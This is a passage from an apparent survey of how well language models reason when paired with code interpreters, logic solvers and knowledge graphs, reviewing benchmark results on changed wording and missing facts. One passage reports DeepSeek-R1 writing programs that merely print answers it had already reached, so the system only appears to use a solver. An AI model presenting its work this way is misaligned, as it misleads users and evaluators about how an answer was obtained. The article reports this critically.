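If we next replace "he responds in kind" with "the letters go both ways", the model may count the pages Mike receives as well as those he writes, which gives 60 pages and 6 hours. The interpreter reports no error, because the arithmetic is right. One model in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* apparently made this mistake even with the original wording. When it wrote and ran its code in steps, it answered 6 hours on all eight attempts.

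The final change adds the sentence "Mike's sister has 4 pen pals." The answer is still 3 if the program stores the 4 without using it, but becomes 7 if the program adds the sister's pen pals to Mike's. When the model translates the problem into logic, it may also write the extra sentence as a formula that the solver can't parse. The solver then rejects the whole problem, including the parts that the model translated correctly.

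### Tests with new numbers and names

The published comparisons broadly fit this example. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each problem with a larger random one of up to seven digits. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Matthew Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems and cited earlier results for older models. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each change removed.

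| Test | Change | Lost in plain text | Lost with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, older models | A much larger number | about 70% | 14% |
| GSM-Plus, older models | Different numbers | 14% | 12% |
| GSM-Plus, older models | Irrelevant information | 32–39% | 41–44% |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-4o | A much larger number | 27% | 14% |
| GSM-Symbolic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | New names and numbers | 1.3% | 1.7% |

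GPT-4o solved 94.6% of the original problems in plain text and 87.7% by writing Python without a worked example. When large numbers made the arithmetic harder, it did better with Python, solving 75.7% of the problems compared with 69.1% in plain text.

GPT-4o also did much worse when the rules were implicit in the meaning of ordinary words. On EntailmentBank, which tests whether a conclusion follows from several written facts, He and Wang report scores of 81.8% in plain text and 27.4% after translation into Prolog, a logic programming language. Readers fill in the unstated connections between such facts without noticing, but a Prolog program lacks them unless the model includes them in the translation.

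For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096), so the test is weak evidence that code made the model less robust. The ranking may depend on a single problem, in which a man buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has. All the methods did well on the original version, but on 11 changed versions the two code methods each failed 9 times and plain-text reasoning failed twice. If every method solved the original, then without those 11 pairs the drop would be about 0.8 points for one-shot code, 0.5 for code in steps and 1.1 for plain-text reasoning.

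Another problem concerns a flower bed 111 feet long. The flowers are a foot wide, with 1.5 feet between them, and the gardener already owns 17. New ones cost $6 each. All three methods answered about $162 every time, while the answer key gives $342. Kutakh attributes this to the model's misunderstanding, though he allows that the dataset could be at fault. It probably is, because the key's answer implies 74 plants, which would need a bed of 183.5 feet. As the problem is worded, the bed holds exactly 45 plants and the answer is $168, so the methods were one plant short.

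*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) has a way of counting that helps explain why the benefit of code can disappear. It compares running a program with asking the model to work out what the program would output. Let $c$ be the share of problems that the executed program gets right. Let $e$ be the share of those that the model gets wrong without running the program, and $r$ the share of the remaining problems that the model gets right without running it. Then

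$$\text{advantage of running the code} = c\,e - (1-c)\,r$$

The same calculation can compare running code with answering in plain text. If an older model has $c = 0.90$, $e = 0.20$ and $r = 0.10$, running the code adds 17 points. If a newer model has $c = 0.96$, $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.40$, running the code subtracts about half a point, because the model rarely makes arithmetic errors and can often answer correctly where its program would have been wrong.

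### Added sentences, negated premises and new wording

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested whether seven models could tell if a conclusion follows from a short text. Each model answered in plain text, with or without written steps, and by translating the text into logic for a theorem prover. The researchers then put irrelevant sentences before the premises. Some came from Wikipedia, some came from another logic test ("All dresses are clothes"), and some were trivially true ("True is not false").

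When models reasoned in plain text, their average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%, while the translation method lost 4 to 11 points. The Wikipedia sentences did little harm, apparently because the models didn't try to translate them. Sentences that already looked like logic did the most harm, lowering the translation method's average to 61%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with translation fell from 84% to 73%, while its step-by-step reasoning in plain text scored 81% with the same sentences added.

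Many of these failures were translations that the prover couldn't read. The empty truths, for example, led models to use symbols for "true" and "false" that the prover's grammar didn't include. With irrelevant sentences added, the three weakest models produced readable formulas for 4% to 37% of the texts, and the system guessed at random on the rest. When the formulas were readable, the translation method beat plain reasoning under most kinds of added sentence, though those texts may also have been easier. It would therefore be sensible to answer in plain text when translation fails.

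The researchers also tried sending error messages back to the model. This reduced the number of unreadable formulas but didn't consistently raise accuracy, probably because many of the corrected formulas were readable but had the wrong meaning.

In a second test, Hoppe and colleagues negated a premise so that the right answer changed, for instance by stating that all men are immortal. All the methods lost 12 to 13 points on average. The translations remained readable, so the programs ran but gave wrong answers. Part of the loss may come from the design of the test, though. In the original set, 340 of 520 answers are "false", while the set with negated premises has equal numbers of "true" and "false". A system that always answered "false" would drop from 65% to 50% without becoming any less robust.

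The choice of logic also affects which additions a solver can handle. In most standard logics, an added fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. If a text states that birds normally fly and later adds that penguins are an exception, the solver needs a logic in which conclusions can be withdrawn. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compared answer set programming, which uses such a logic, with a solver for ordinary logical constraints. On one test of reasoning with exceptions, a language model paired with answer set programming scored 92.9%, while one paired with the constraint solver scored 35.8%, barely above guessing. The pairing with the constraint solver did better on puzzles with fixed constraints.

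Fewer studies have tested rewording. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Most of the larger models did better this way than by writing the plan themselves. Changing individual words did little harm, but accuracy fell as the descriptions became more natural, so a test that only swaps synonyms would miss this weakness.

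In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), two models translated mathematical statements into languages that proof-checking software can read. Closely paraphrasing a statement changed whether its translation compiled and how well it matched a reference translation. The matching score is rough because it counts overlapping words and symbols, so it can mark down a correct translation that uses different notation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) applies a better criterion to whole proofs by checking whether a translation stays fully correct when the proof is paraphrased in four styles. Neither experiment compares translation with the same model reasoning in plain text.

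### Does the solver still help reasoning models?

Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether using code helps them. The researchers generated 35,368 questions from 100 university-level problems, such as integrals and limits, by adding symbols, inserting numbers or multiplying parts of a formula by complicated expressions equal to 1. They told each model either to use Python or to work without a computer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with code, then without it.

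| Model | Original problems | Changed numbers | Equivalent but longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 / 40 | 61 / 32 | 15 / 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 / 79 | 66 / 65 | 31 / 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91 / 87 | 68 / 64 | 54 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 / 95 | 68 / 73 | 73 / 85 |
| o4-mini | 92 / 95 | 75 / 78 | 79 / 79 |

Using code nearly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy but did not improve that of the two strongest models in the table. Even for GPT-4o, code mostly raised accuracy throughout and changed robustness little. When the numbers changed, its accuracy fell by 19% in relative terms with or without code. Code did reduce the loss on a separate set of questions with many random two- and three-digit numbers, from 46% to 22%.

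The software can't solve many of these problems directly, even though they contain almost no words and should be easy to translate into Python. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, solved only 39% of the questions on its own, and Shalyt and colleagues found a limit that WolframAlpha, a commercial system, got wrong. In one case, neither GPT-4o nor the algebra software could solve an integral alone, but the software solved it after GPT-4o had simplified it. This requires the model to divide the work properly between itself and the software. *From Proof to Program* (2025) suggests that such cooperation is often needed. A language model judged Python useful but not sufficient for 1,448 of the paper's 2,569 competition problems.

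Solvers should have a clearer advantage when a problem requires a large search. In logic-grid puzzles, each clue rules out some arrangements of houses, owners and pets, and a solver can try the rest systematically. GPT-4o solved 71.7% of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic test when He and Wang gave it a Python constraint solver and one worked example. On the public leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 28.2% answering in plain text.

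Later models have made that result out of date. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared translating problems for a solver with answering them directly. It used 100 problems from each of four tasks, which were ZebraLogic and planning calendars, trips and meetings. It tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and two non-reasoning models. Translation did worse than direct answers in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a task (the abstract gives the total as 15), and in 4 of 8 for the non-reasoning models. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan, so failed runs alone don't explain the result.

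Translation also became less accurate as the number of constraints grew. In 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Each extra constraint is another opportunity for a mistake, even though it shouldn't make the others harder to state. Most of the mistakes the researchers examined were simple misreadings, such as allowing meetings between 9:00 and 16:00 when the problem allowed them until 18:00. A solver given the wrong hours can return a plan that fits the program but violates a constraint in the original problem.

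Some programs didn't contain the constraints. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved a trip-planning problem in its own reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed the answer. Nobody can check the answer by reading such a program, and the interpreter does none of the solving, even though the system looks like a hybrid.

In these tests, the solver's advantage has shrunk or disappeared as models have improved. The older translation systems had no advantage in handling irrelevant sentences. None of the models tested is among today's most capable, and Amonkar and colleagues varied the size of the problems but not their wording. A solver could still be the better choice for much larger searches, or when a user needs a program to inspect. In school arithmetic, the stronger models that Golsefid tested leave little room for a solver to improve the results.

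### Facts from a knowledge graph

In the second design, software finds the entities that a question mentions and gives the model facts about them from a knowledge graph. Alternatively, the model explores the graph itself, one link at a time. *iQUEST* (2025) gives the example of a question about the colours of the school that publishes the *Harvard Review*. The system needs to find the school first and then its colours. The graph returned an identification code for the school but no name, and the search could not continue.

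*iQUEST* also compares a Llama model with 3 billion parameters with and without a knowledge graph. Adding the graph raised the model's score from 10.2% to 14.8% on one set of complex questions and from 18.5% to 29.1% on GrailQA, which tests generalisation. But it lowered the score from 46.5% to 30.5% on WebQSP and from 47.9% to 40.0% on WebQuestions. A small model can thus do worse with a knowledge graph than without one, even when no facts have been removed from the graph.

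Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, designed a more systematic test of missing facts. They keep the question and the right answer the same, delete some of the facts around the question and run the same system again. With ten facts and a severity of 30%, they delete three. They choose the facts at random, near the entities in the question, by type of relation, or near the answer. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ with all the facts and $s_i'$ the score after the deletion, the loss over $n$ questions is

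$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - s_i')$$

The main comparison used 1,050 questions and four kinds of system, including language models that received the facts directly and agents that explored the graph. Deleting facts near the answer caused the largest losses. Deleting facts near the entities in the question often made no difference and sometimes improved the answers, presumably because some of those facts were distracting. Two graphs that are both 70% complete can therefore differ greatly in quality.

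This score counts a system as robust even when it answers correctly from the language model's memory after the only supporting fact has been removed. A system that reports that it no longer has enough information loses as many points as one that invents an answer, although declining to answer would be better for medical or legal questions.

Designers can fill gaps in a knowledge graph from another source. A system called GoG has the language model generate the missing facts, but *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) warns that these may be wrong or out of date. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes a system that instead searches the web, more often as the graph becomes less complete. This system outperformed GoG at every level of completeness tested. Much of its robustness presumably comes from the web pages, so a fair baseline would be the same model with web search and no graph. *Divide by Question,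 Conquer by Agent* (2025) reports that its own graph-based system became steadily less accurate as the researchers removed more of the facts that supported the answers.

A language model may also repeat false facts that it is given. Hoppe and colleagues cite RECALL, a 2023 benchmark that gave language models false statements in place of facts from knowledge bases. The models were generally susceptible to these statements, and simple remedies didn't help much. It is hard to find comparable tests of current models that query a knowledge graph, or tests that reword the question. New wording could easily stop the software from matching, for example, "the shades its teams wear" to the relation "school colours".

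An ontology or graph can also check an answer after the model has written it, much as the small traffic-sign ontology checks a network's label. Here, though, software first has to turn the model's sentences into facts, and that translation can fail too.

Checking a statement against a graph is harder when the graph doesn't contain it. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) points out that such a statement may be false or just unrecorded. Suppose a model makes 100 statements, 90 of them true, and the graph records 70% of the true ones and nothing false. A checker that rejects everything it can't find removes all 10 false statements but also 27 true ones. A checker that rejects only contradictions keeps all the true statements, but also any false one that doesn't contradict the graph. Neither rule suits every use, and the first rejects more true statements as the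 graph loses facts. Published measurements of how well ontology checks on language models withstand changed questions or damaged axioms are hard to find.

### Is a model that runs its own code a hybrid?

Many language models can now write a program, run it and use the output. Researchers disagree about whether that makes them hybrids. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) counts ChatGPT's code execution as a neurosymbolic tool, and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) does the same for all agents that run generated code. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* calls systems that combine language models with interpreters, tests and verification software increasingly neurosymbolic. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) accepts the label but describes running a model and a solver one after the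 other as a poor form of integration. Critics reply that calling ordinary coding tools neurosymbolic makes the term too broad.

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a borderline case. The language model writes its reasoning in symbolic notation but applies the rules itself, without a solver or any other separate symbolic component.

When a learned model is paired with a symbolic program, robustness depends partly on who writes the program and when. In DeepProbLog, a person writes the program before the system receives any image, so a change to the image can't change the program. A language model paired with an interpreter writes a new program for each question, so rewording the question can change the program. Only the interpreter's own rules, such as those of arithmetic, stay fixed. Arguments for robustness that rely on fixed expert knowledge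 therefore don't apply to these models.

The definition also affects a broader dispute described in Scientific American. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake", while Gary Marcus is one of the best-known advocates of hybrids. Success with code that a model writes for itself supports Marcus's view only under the broad definition, and it hardly contradicts Sutton's, because nobody crafted the code by hand.

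Experimenters who want to study the network alone have to switch the tools off. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles without tools, on the grounds that well-known programs can solve the puzzles and running one would reveal little about a model's own reasoning. That is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but someone choosing a product needs to know how it performs with its tools on. If the "plain" model in a comparison can run code, both systems are hybrids under the broad definition, so a small difference between them doesn't show that symbolic components are useless.

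A clearer experiment would use the same model in four ways:

| Version | What the step from the previous version measures |
|---|---|
| Reasons in words, with tools off | (starting point) |
| Writes a program and predicts its output | The effect of writing in code |
| Writes a program and an interpreter runs it | The effect of exact calculation |
| Fills in the inputs to a program that an expert wrote | The effect of fixed expert knowledge |

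The tester would also need to record what each version did, because a model that has an interpreter may not use it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems when it could, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 66.4%. Both solved 99.2% of the problems from one mathematics competition. A program that only prints an answer the model has already found shouldn't count as using the interpreter.
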